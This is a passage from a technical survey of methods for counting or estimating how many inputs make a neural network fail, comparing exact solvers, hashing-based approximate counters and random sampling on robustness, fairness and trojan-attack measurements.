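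| Case | Condition | Value of h | Inputs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | s ≤ 3 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Between | 4 ≤ s ≤ 27 | integer with 4h ≤ s ≤ 4h + 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Upper limit | s ≥ 28 | 7 | 0 | – |

Z3 rules out the upper-limit path because s never exceeds 12. The other two paths contribute 0 and 4 failures, so k is 4 and R is 21/25 = 0.84.

### Why the counts add up

The total counts each failing input exactly once. Every sum meets exactly one of the three conditions, so every input follows exactly one path. An input can't appear twice on that path, because the rounding inequalities allow only one integer for each new variable.

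A slightly looser encoding would make the count wrong. If the upper inequality were s ≤ 4h + 4, the input (4, 0), whose sum is 12, would allow both h = 2 and h = 3 and would count as two failures. A yes-or-no verifier would still give the right verdict for network A, so an encoding that works for a verifier may not work for a counter.

When Z3 cannot decide whether a path is possible, VerQ2 keeps the path. This can waste time but doesn't distort the result, because an impossible path has no solutions to count.

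### Keeping the number of solver calls down

In the worst case, a network with n neurons outside the input layer requires on the order of 3^n calls to Z3. The Parkinson's network with 60 hidden neurons has two outputs, so n is 62 and 3^n is about 4·10^29.

The actual number is far lower because most combinations of cases are impossible. Each possible path contains at least one input, so the example region of 1,089 inputs has at most 1,089 possible paths. In a small region, many neurons also stay in the same case for every input, so they don't need to be split.

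Checking paths still takes most of the time in symbolic execution, and Downing and colleagues use two methods to avoid calls to Z3. In one, VerQ2 records whether each value in the network can be negative, zero or positive, which gives eight possible combinations, including "none". Hidden neurons are never negative after the ReLU, so if a neuron in the next layer has only negative weights and a negative bias, its sum must be negative. VerQ2 can then select the lower limit as the only possible case without calling Z3. It also leaves out conditions that the signs already guarantee, which keeps the formulas shorter.

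Signs are much less informative than the intervals that Henzinger and colleagues used to shrink their bit-vector formulas. In network A, sums of 12 and 28 have the same sign, so VerQ2 has to use Z3 to check whether the upper limit is possible.

The other method reuses solutions. When Z3 finds that a path is possible, it supplies an input that follows that path. The input must fall into one of the next neuron's three cases, so that case needs no solver call. For network A, the input (0, 0) gives a sum of 0, which shows that the lower limit is possible. Evaluating a known input is much quicker than searching for a new one.

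Both methods saved time on the Iris networks, which classify flowers by four measurements. Using both together saved more, and the gain grew with the size of the network. On the medical datasets, where the networks have more inputs, the combined gain was smaller. The average speedup was 1.43 times for the Parkinson's networks with three inputs varying and 1.13 times for the breast cancer networks with five inputs varying. These averages leave out tests that timed out both with and without the optimizations.

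### Choosing a counter

VerQ2 needs a model counter to compute the size of the region and to count the solutions at the end of each path. If the inputs vary independently, the region's size is the product of the number of allowed values for each input. The breast cancer tests also required one input to be greater than another, so multiplying these numbers no longer gives the region's size.

Downing and colleagues tried four counters. Z3 can count by finding a solution, excluding it and repeating, as in the previous section. ABC builds an automaton that represents all the solutions and computes the count from it. LattE and Barvinok use a geometric algorithm that counts the integer points inside a shape with flat sides.

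The geometric tools couldn't count even simple paths within an hour. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* suggests this is because their running time depends heavily on the number of variables. LattE handles up to about 16 variables, or 7 in hard random cases. Every neuron between its limits adds a variable, so even a small network can have too many.

For the size of the region, ABC took 0.01 seconds in every test, while Z3 took up to 80 seconds because it lists the inputs one by one. For the paths, the team compared the two on 160 tests with Iris networks, with a limit of 10 minutes that ABC could overrun. Adding up their results by depth gives:

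| Hidden layers | Tests | Exact with Z3 | Exact with ABC | Average time, Z3 | Average time, ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 33 | 18 s | 507 s |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 60 | 62 s | 113 s |
| 3 | 40 | 27 | 40 | 74 s | 129 s |

Downing and colleagues chose Z3 for the paths because it was faster, but on the deeper networks ABC gave an exact count in all 100 tests and Z3 in only 75. ABC was the better choice there for anyone who cares more about exact counts than speed. Each of these regions contains only 289 inputs (17 values for each of two measurements), so running the network on every input would have been much faster than using either counter.

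ABC counted the inputs that keep the correct classification, so an unfinished count gives a lower limit on R. Z3 counted the failures, so an unfinished count gives an upper limit. Running both on the same region would therefore give both limits.

Z3's work grows with the number of solutions it has to find, so counting failures suits it when failures are rare. In the region with 2,951,578,112 inputs and exactly 374 failures, Z3 has to find those 374 and then confirm on each path that there are no more. To count the successes, it would have to find more than 2.9 billion solutions. If nearly every input failed, counting successes would take less work, but the user seldom knows this beforehand.

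### What the Parkinson's tests produced

The main experiment consists of the 160 tests on Parkinson's networks mentioned earlier. Downing and colleagues used 16 networks with one to three hidden layers and ten regions for each. The region with 374 failures is probably one of these, since its size is 7^8·8^3, which fits 11 varying measurements with seven or eight values each. VerQ2 had 30 minutes per test. The team also estimated how long it would take to run the network on every input, by multiplying the average time per input by the size of the region:

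| Result | Tests | VerQ2, average | All inputs, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, R = 1 | 114 | 56 s | 22 h |
| Exact, R below 1 | 5 | 74 s | 25 h |
| Upper limit on R only | 41 | 1,088 s | 25 h |

When VerQ2 finished, it was more than a thousand times faster than trying every input. The comparison somewhat favors VerQ2, because a user can easily spread the inputs over many processors. The advantage also disappears for small regions. These estimates imply about 30 microseconds per input, so trying all 1,089 inputs of the example region would take about 0.03 seconds.

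A yes-or-no verifier would have been enough in the 114 tests with R = 1. In another 41, the user got only the number of failures found so far, which gives an upper bound on R but no lower bound. The count therefore added exact information in only 5 of the 160 tests.

This pattern arises because Z3 finds failures one at a time, so VerQ2 can finish only if there are few of them. In the region where it stopped after 10,179 failures, it found between five and six per second, assuming it used the full 30 minutes. That region has 3.86 billion inputs, and if one percent of them failed, counting them at this pace would take about eleven weeks. VerQ2 thus gives exact answers mostly for networks that are robust or almost robust. A count would be most useful for comparing two fragile networks, but VerQ2 often cannot settle that comparison unless the region is small.

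### Counting solutions of bit-vector formulas

VerQ2 counts the solutions of integer constraints, and a newer tool counts the solutions of bit-vector formulas. Shaw and Meel (2026), in *CSB*, describe the newer tool as the first exact counter for the theory of bit-vectors. It translates the formula into Boolean clauses, as a bit-vector solver does, and passes them to Ganak, a Boolean model counter.

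An exact Boolean counter typically picks a variable, counts the solutions with the variable true and those with it false, and adds the two numbers. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, the counter counts each group's solutions separately and multiplies the results. It also stores the count for each group it solves, in case the same group comes up again.

The translation has to preserve the number of solutions, and many of the shortcuts in SMT solvers don't. For example, assigning true to every variable that never appears negated would leave only one of the three solutions of "p or q". Shaw and Meel therefore switched off all such simplifications in STP, the solver they built CSB on. Translating formulas into clauses also introduces helper variables. The clauses must allow only one value of each helper variable for each solution of the original formula, or that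 solution would be counted more than once.

CSB can also count the different values of a chosen set of variables, ignoring the rest. For a network, the natural choice is the inputs. In the query for network A, the line

```
(declare-projvar x1 x2)
```

before the "check-sat" command tells CSB to count pairs of inputs, and the correct answer is 4. For network B it is 17. Counting complete solutions would give the same numbers.

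Shaw and Meel tested CSB on 661 formulas from software analysis and cryptography, with an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. It counted 418 of them exactly. With an approximate counter in place of Ganak, it handled 640. (The paper's introduction gives 640 as the number of exact counts, but its table of results assigns that number to the approximate mode.)

None of these formulas describes a neural network, and networks are likely to be difficult for CSB. The test formulas have 205 constraints on average, whereas the digit classifier with 890 neurons needs 318 equations that contain up to 52,544 products. The classifier's clauses are also unlikely to fall into separate groups, because every neuron depends on the whole layer before it. CSB's exact mode did better when it counted over only chosen variables, handling 643 of 661 formulas. But for most of these, the team had picked 30 percent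 of the variables at random, so the result gives little evidence of how CSB would perform when counting over all the inputs of a network.

### Decision diagrams for one-bit networks

VerQ2 shows that quantitative verification is possible for some networks more general than binarized ones, although Yang and colleagues wrote as recently as 2025 that methods for such networks could not do it. But binarized networks allow a kind of exact counting in which the amount of computation doesn't depend directly on the number of failures. BDD4BNN, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, stores whole sets of inputs as binary decision diagrams.

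A binary decision diagram is a graph in which each node tests one input bit and has two outgoing edges, one for true and one for false. Every path tests bits in the same order and ends in "accept" or "reject". The diagram represents the set of inputs whose paths end in "accept". To keep it small, the software merges identical subgraphs and removes nodes whose two edges lead to the same place.

This suits binarized neurons, whose output depends only on whether at least a certain number of bits agree with the weights. The diagram needs to remember only how many more agreements it still needs. For "at least 2 of the bits x1, x2 and x3 are true", four nodes are enough:

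| Node | Still needed | If true | If false | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 1 | accept | reject | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| x2 | 1 | accept | x3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| x2 | 2 | x3 | reject | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| x1 | 2 | x2, 1 needed | x2, 2 needed | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The last column shows the counts, computed from the end back to the first node, x1. Each node's count is the sum of the counts from its two successors. An edge that skips a bit doubles the count, since the skipped bit can be true or false, which is why the second row has a 2. The count at x1 is the total, 4.

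The computation visits each node once, however many inputs the diagram accepts. For "at least 50 of 100 bits", the diagram has at most 2,550 nodes but accepts more than 6·10^29 inputs. The Z3 loop would need a separate call for each input.

The difficult part is building the diagram for a whole network. Zhang and colleagues start with a diagram for the region, which contains all images that differ from the original in at most r pixels. This is also a condition on the number of agreeing bits. They then add the network one layer at a time, considering only the patterns that the previous layer can produce for this region, and combine each new diagram with the one built so far. The result is one diagram per class, and together these divide up the region. The number of failures is the size of the region minus the count for the correct class.

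The separate diagrams also give the number of failing inputs for each wrong class. When up to two pixels were flipped, one of the larger networks misclassified images near a handwritten 1 only as a 2, and images near a 5 only as a 3. The diagrams show which pixel values all failures of one kind have in common. Because a diagram compactly lists every failing input, a device could use it to recognize one by following a single path through it.

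### How large the diagrams become

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on binarized digit classifiers, with ten images for each network, a limit of eight hours per diagram and 128 gigabytes of memory. The average times to build the diagrams were:

| Layers | 2 flipped pixels | 4 flipped pixels | 6 flipped pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-10-10 | 0.01 s | 0.11 s | 2.9 s |
| 100-50-10 | 0.25 s | 109 s | 4.9 h, 5 timeouts |
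| 100-100-10 | 0.65 s | 653 s | out of memory on all 10 |
| 100-100-50-10 | 2.0 s | 1,429 s | out of memory on all 10 |
| 784-30-50-50-50-10 | 5.5 s | 6.6 s | 238 s |
| 784-50-50-50-50-10 | 12.4 s | 16.9 s | 3.1 h, 1 timeout |

Once the diagrams existed, the rest of the analysis usually took less than 10 seconds.

The networks with 784 inputs were easier than some with 100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably matters most. A first layer of 30 neurons can pass on fewer different patterns than one of 100, and the later layers receive only those patterns.

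The size of the region also affects how long counting takes. With no limit on the number of flipped pixels, counting took three hours and 153 million nodes for a network with 36 inputs, and timed out for one with 64 inputs.

Flipping up to six pixels of a 784-pixel image gives a region of about 3.2·10^14 images, the largest that BDD4BNN counted. For eight of the ten test digits, it showed that the network with 30 neurons in its first layer misclassifies no image in the region, in times between 30 seconds and about three hours. A yes-or-no verifier could also have established these zero counts, as it could most of VerQ2's exact results. BDD4BNN's advantage is in regions that contain failures. For a network with layers of 100, 50, 20 and 10, it found an average of 1,829,103 failures among about 4.1 million images, in 45 seconds.

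The method doesn't extend easily to more bits. A diagram for a weighted sum has to keep track of the sum so far. With one-bit values, 784 products can produce only 785 different sums. In the 8-bit digit classifier from the earlier sections, the sum can lie anywhere from about −25.6 million to 25.4 million, so a diagram for a single neuron could need millions of nodes for each input bit. Binarizing that classifier first would not help, because the result would be a different network with different failures.

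Exact counts can also be used to check approximate ones. Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ, the tool from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, which estimates the number of failures to within a factor of 1.8 with at least 80 percent confidence. On the 115 tests that both tools finished, BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster, averaged by network and radius. NPAQ's estimate was within that factor of the exact count in 89 tests, or 77 percent. This is below 80 percent, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but only by three tests, which could easily be chance.

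## Estimating the failure rate with a stated error

Exact counters finish mainly on very small networks or on regions with few failures. An approximate count is often enough if the user knows how far off it may be. One way to get it is to use the solver to count only a random part of the solutions. Another is to run the network on random inputs, without a solver.

### Counting is hard even with one-bit weights

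An NP problem is to decide whether a certificate exists, and the matching problem in the class #P (read "sharp P") is to count the certificates. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula is #P-hard, as *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* notes.

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* proves that counting is #P-hard for binarized networks too. The proof turns any Boolean formula written as clauses into a network, using +1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause becomes a neuron with weight 1 for each plain variable and −1 for each negated one. For "p or not q", the sum p − q is −2 if the clause is false and at least 0 if it is true. Adding a bias of 1 changes these values to −1 and at least 1, so the sign function returns −1 exactly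 when the clause is false. The output neuron sums the n clause neurons and subtracts n, giving 0 if every clause is true and a negative number otherwise. The network therefore accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula, so counting them is as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

The printed proof needs two small corrections. It sets the bias to m for a clause with m literals, but the neuron would then return +1 even for a false clause. The bias should be m − 1. The proof also gives every occurrence of a variable its own input, so the property has to require that copies of the same variable have the same value.

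Some of the difficulty remains when the count is approximate. An estimate that is always within a fixed factor of the true count is 0 exactly when the count is 0, so it also decides whether a solution exists. SAT solvers often answer that NP question quickly, so approximate counters replace one exact count with many yes-or-no queries.

### The factor and the confidence

The user of such a counter chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. If k is the true number of failures, the estimate c must satisfy

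k/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)·k

with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability concerns the counter's own random choices. It doesn't depend on which inputs occur in use.

Most tools default to ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For the region with 374 failures among 2.95 billion inputs, the estimate would then lie between 208 and 673 with at least 80 percent probability. The error is relative to k, so the guarantee is as useful for rare failures as for common ones.

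Comparing two networks is harder. Each true count can differ from its estimate by a factor of up to 1.8, so the guarantee establishes which network fails more often only if the estimates differ by a factor of more than 3.24 (1.8²). The probability that both estimates are within a factor of 1.8 is guaranteed only to be at least 60 percent.

### Counting one cell and multiplying

These counters use hashing to split the solutions at random into cells of similar size. The counter picks about half of the input bits at random and tosses a coin to decide whether the number of ones among them must be even or odd. Each solution meets this parity constraint with probability one half, and any two solutions do so independently, so about half of the solutions should remain. With m such constraints there are 2^m cells, each with about k/2^m solutions.

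Network B from the earlier sections, for example, has 17 failing inputs. Suppose one constraint requires the lowest bits of x1 and x2 to be equal, so that both numbers are even or both are odd. Nine failures meet it, so the estimate is 2·9 = 18. Adding a second constraint, that the middle bit of x2 is 0, divides the inputs into four cells. The cell that meets both constraints has five failures, and the others have four, five and three. Multiplying a cell's count by four gives an estimate of 20, 16 or 12, depending on the cell.

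Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, describe the full procedure for their tool pact. It begins by computing the largest cell it is willing to list:

1 + 9.84·(1 + ε/(1 + ε))·(1 + 1/ε)².

For ε = 0.8, the threshold is about 73. The tool lists solutions of the original formula one at a time. If there are fewer than 73, it returns the exact number. Otherwise it searches for the number of parity constraints, m, at which the cell first becomes small enough to list, counts the solutions in that cell, and multiplies the count by 2^m.

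A single round can give an estimate that is far off, so pact repeats it with new random constraints and takes the median, which is far off only if about half of the estimates are. It runs 17·log(3/δ) rounds, rounded up, which is several dozen for δ = 0.2.

For 374 failures, three constraints leave about 47 in a cell. Listing all 374 directly would take fewer solver calls than several dozen rounds of hashing, so hashing reduces the number of calls only when k is large. If 250 million inputs fail, 22 constraints leave about 60 in a cell, and the counter needs on the order of ten thousand calls instead of 250 million.

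### What NPAQ measured

NPAQ, the tool from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, translates binarized networks into clauses and passes them to the hashing counter ApproxMC. NPAQ counts over the input bits only, because its translation can leave helper variables free. The team tested 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. NPAQ finished 1,025 of 1,056 counts within 24 hours each. Its running time did not depend noticeably on the size of the count, unlike that of VerQ2, which lists failures one by one.

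The robustness tests described earlier used small black-and-white digits and had average failure rates of 10 to 39 percent. Even the largest regions contained only 75.3 million images, so running the network on every image would probably have been quicker. At 30 microseconds per image, the time estimated earlier for the Parkinson's networks, this would take about 38 minutes for a region of that size.

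The team also checked whether adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, makes binarized networks more robust. In 11 of 16 cases, the retrained network had more failures than the original. However, no retrained network's average differs from the original's by more than a factor of 1.9, so the counter's guarantee alone does not establish which network has more failures.

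For fairness, NPAQ counted pairs of people who differ only in one sensitive feature and for whom a network predicts different incomes. The networks used 66 binary features from census data, far too many to try every combination. Changing the person from female to male had these effects, in percent of all pairs:

| Hidden layers | Same prediction | Higher for the man | Lower for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
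| 100 | 89.17 | 9.13 | 2.07 |
| 50-20 | 74.94 | 18.69 | 6.58 |
| 100-50 | 80.04 | 9.34 | 12.11 |
| 200-100-100 | 83.86 | 5.84 | 10.19 |

The estimated direction of the bias differs between networks, but given the factor of 3.24, only the first row's difference is large enough to prove a direction. The actual errors were probably much smaller than the guarantee allows. The three shares in each row should add up to 100 percent, and their sums range from 98.4 to 103.1 across all four networks and three features (gender, race and marital status). Tightening the tolerance from ε = 0.8 to ε = 0.1 on three fairness counts also changed the estimates by less than 10 percent, but took 16 times as long on average. The longer running time is plausible because the cell size given by the formula rises from 73 to about 1,300. The earlier comparison with BDD4BNN's exact counts was less favorable to NPAQ.

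A trojan attack trains a network to return a class the attacker chose for any image that contains a certain pattern, the trigger. Researchers usually measure the attack's success on test images with the trigger added. NPAQ instead counted over all 2^96 images that contain the trigger. The two measures could differ widely. One network returned the attacker's class for 77.7 percent of the test images but only 0.19 percent of all 2^96, and another for 12 percent of the test images but 25 percent of all 2^96. The team saved each network at three stages of training, and the same stage scored highest on both measures in only 10 of 20 cases.

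These results are a poor measure of how dangerous the attack is, because almost all of the 2^96 images look like noise. A network without the trojan must also assign each noise image to some class, so only a comparison with such a network could show the trojan's effect.

Neither the fairness nor the trojan results needed a solver. The smallest trojan share in the paper is 0.15 percent, and about 256,000 random images would estimate it to within a tenth of its value with 95 percent confidence. The case for hashing depends on much rarer events, and the paper makes this point when explaining why it does not use sampling.

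### Newer counters for bit-vector formulas

NPAQ handles only one-bit weights, but the hashing method works for any formula that a solver can decide. Shaw and Meel's bit-vector counter CSB also uses ApproxMC, and it produced approximate counts for 640 formulas. SMTApproxMC, an earlier approximate counter for bit-vectors, counted 111 from the same set. Much of the improvement comes from a preprocessing step that looks for a small set of bits that determine all the others, so the parity constraints need to cover only those bits. Without this step, ApproxMC counted only about 170 formulas. In a network query, the input bits determine all the others.

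CSB can also sample solutions almost uniformly, so each has nearly the same chance of being drawn. It took a median of 78 seconds to produce 500 solutions. For a network, these would be typical failures, unlike the counterexamples that a solver happens to reach first.

The tool pact extends hashing to formulas that mix bit-vectors with real or floating-point numbers. It counted the solutions of 456 of 3,119 formulas, while the best earlier tool did so for 83. On 64 formulas with known counts, Shaw and Meel found an average error of 3 percent and a maximum of 26 percent, where the guarantee allowed 80 percent. They also tried constraints built from multiplication, which can split the solutions into many cells at once, but pact then handled at most 40 formulas because the arithmetic slowed the solver down.

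Neither paper names a neural network among its test formulas, so we don't know how well these counters work on quantized networks. They may be too slow. Ten thousand queries would take about 14 hours even at 5 seconds each, the median that Henzinger and colleagues reached on their 6-bit digit classifier, and the parity constraints make each query harder. A random constraint on an image of 784 8-bit pixels would link about 3,100 bits. The Parkinson's networks, with 11 varying measurements of about three bits each, look like a more promising place to start.

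### Running the network on random inputs

Sampling needs no formula. A program draws inputs at random from the region, runs the network on them, and records the share that fail. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) built their tool Provero on this idea in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. The user sets a threshold θ for the failure share p, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If p is at most θ, Provero returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is greater than θ + η, it returns "no" with at least the same probability. If p is between the two limits, it may return either answer.

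The number of samples depends on how close the alternatives are. To distinguish p ≤ θ1 from p > θ2, Provero takes

N = (√(3·θ1) + √(2·θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² · ln(1/δ)

samples. With δ = 0.01, distinguishing 10 percent from 25 percent takes about 320 samples, while distinguishing 10 percent from 10.1 takes 4.6 million. Provero therefore starts with wide gaps on both sides of the threshold and halves them until a test settles the question.

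In the paper's example, the true share is 30 percent, the threshold is 10 percent and η is 0.001. Provero needs 4,246 samples, compared with 55 million for the paper's formula for estimating p directly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, guarantees the same accuracy as that formula with about 10.6 million samples, so Provero still needs far fewer, but the paper's comparison overstates the difference.

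Provero only runs the network, so it can check networks far too large for any solver. Baluta and colleagues applied it to image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden neurons, about 27,000 times as many as in EQV's largest network. Given 2,000 seconds per case, it left fewer than 2 percent of the cases on the largest classifiers undecided.

They also measured, for each image, the largest perturbation at which Provero certified a failure share below one in a thousand. Across the images for one network, this radius correlated strongly (average coefficient 0.86) with the smallest perturbation at which a gradient attack succeeded. Sampling can thus indicate which images are easier to attack, but it does not show that any image is safe.

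### When failures are rare

The chance that n random inputs all miss the failures is (1 − p)^n. For 374 failures among 2,951,578,112 inputs, p is about 1.27·10^−7, and the chance falls to 5 percent at

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 23.6 million.

A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure therefore requires about 24 million samples, which take 12 minutes at 30 microseconds each. Estimating the failure rate to within a tenth of its value, with the same confidence, would take about 3 billion samples. That is more than the number of inputs in the region, so it would be faster to run the network on every input.

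A sample without failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate p. If n random inputs all pass, p is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After a million passing inputs, this region could still contain about 8,800 failures.

### VerQ2 against sampling

Downing and colleagues compared VerQ2 with Provero on their 160 Parkinson's tests. They rewrote Provero for fixed-point inputs and added a binary search over θ, so that it returned a range for R. Both tools had 30 minutes per test, with η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 for Provero:

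| VerQ2's result | Tests | VerQ2, average time | Provero, average time | Provero's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, R = 1 | 114 | 56 s | 1,800 s | range of 0.00195 for R |
| Exact, R below 1 | 5 | 74 s | 1,800 s | range of 0.00195 for R |
| Upper limit on R only | 41 | 1,088 s | 1,715 s | upper limit lower by 0.056 on average |

VerQ2 was clearly better in the 119 tests that it finished, but sampling can do better there than the table shows. The range of 0.00195 is 1/512, the width left after halving the interval from 0 to 1 nine times. One more halving would have brought it below η and ended the search, so the range seems to depend more on the chosen settings than on the time available. In 30 minutes, a program could run the network on about 60 million random inputs. If none failed, it could conclude with 99 percent confidence that fewer than one input in ten million fails, but it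 could not prove that R is 1.

In the other 41 tests, Provero gave the more informative answer. VerQ2 finds perhaps ten thousand failures among billions of inputs before its time runs out, so its upper limit was probably close to 1 in every case. Provero's limit was lower by 0.056 on average, a difference that Downing and colleagues describe as small. If VerQ2's limit was near 1, that difference means that at least about 5 or 6 percent of the inputs fail on average, which VerQ2's answer does not show.

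The team also ran random sampling, without repeated inputs, for as long as VerQ2 had taken on each test. They report that VerQ2 did better overall, even with the regions where R is 1 excluded. This seems to conflict with the figure of 5 or 6 percent, at which a sampler would find well over a thousand failures per second. Both results are possible if a few of the 41 regions contain very many failures and most contain very few.

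### Comparing the guarantees

The methods make statements of very different strength about the same region. For the one with 374 failures, where k is again the number of failures, a user could learn the following:

| Method | What the user learns | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verifier | k is at least 1 | none |
| Exact count | k is 374 | none |
| Exact count, stopped after 200 failures | k is at least 200 | none |
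| Hashing, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 | k is within a factor of 1.8 of an estimate | up to 20% |
| One million random inputs, no failure seen | k is at most about 8,800 | up to 5% |
| Provero answers "yes", θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 | k is at most about 5.9 million | up to 1% |

"None" assumes that the software is correct. The chances of error also depend partly on the choice of δ, and lowering δ takes little extra computation because the number of rounds or samples that hashing and Provero need grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering ε or η takes much more computation, because the work can grow with the square of 1/ε or 1/η.

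If the region had no failures, the yes-or-no verifier would prove it. A hashing counter would also prove it, because it looks for up to 73 solutions before adding any random constraint and would find none. Random sampling could prove it only by covering the whole region.

After a "satisfiable" verdict, running the network on a million random inputs is sensible because it takes only about 30 seconds on a network of this size. If one percent of the inputs fail, the sample will contain about 10,000 failures and give the rate to within about 2 percent of its value. Hashing or an exact count is worth the extra hours only if the sample contains few failures or none.
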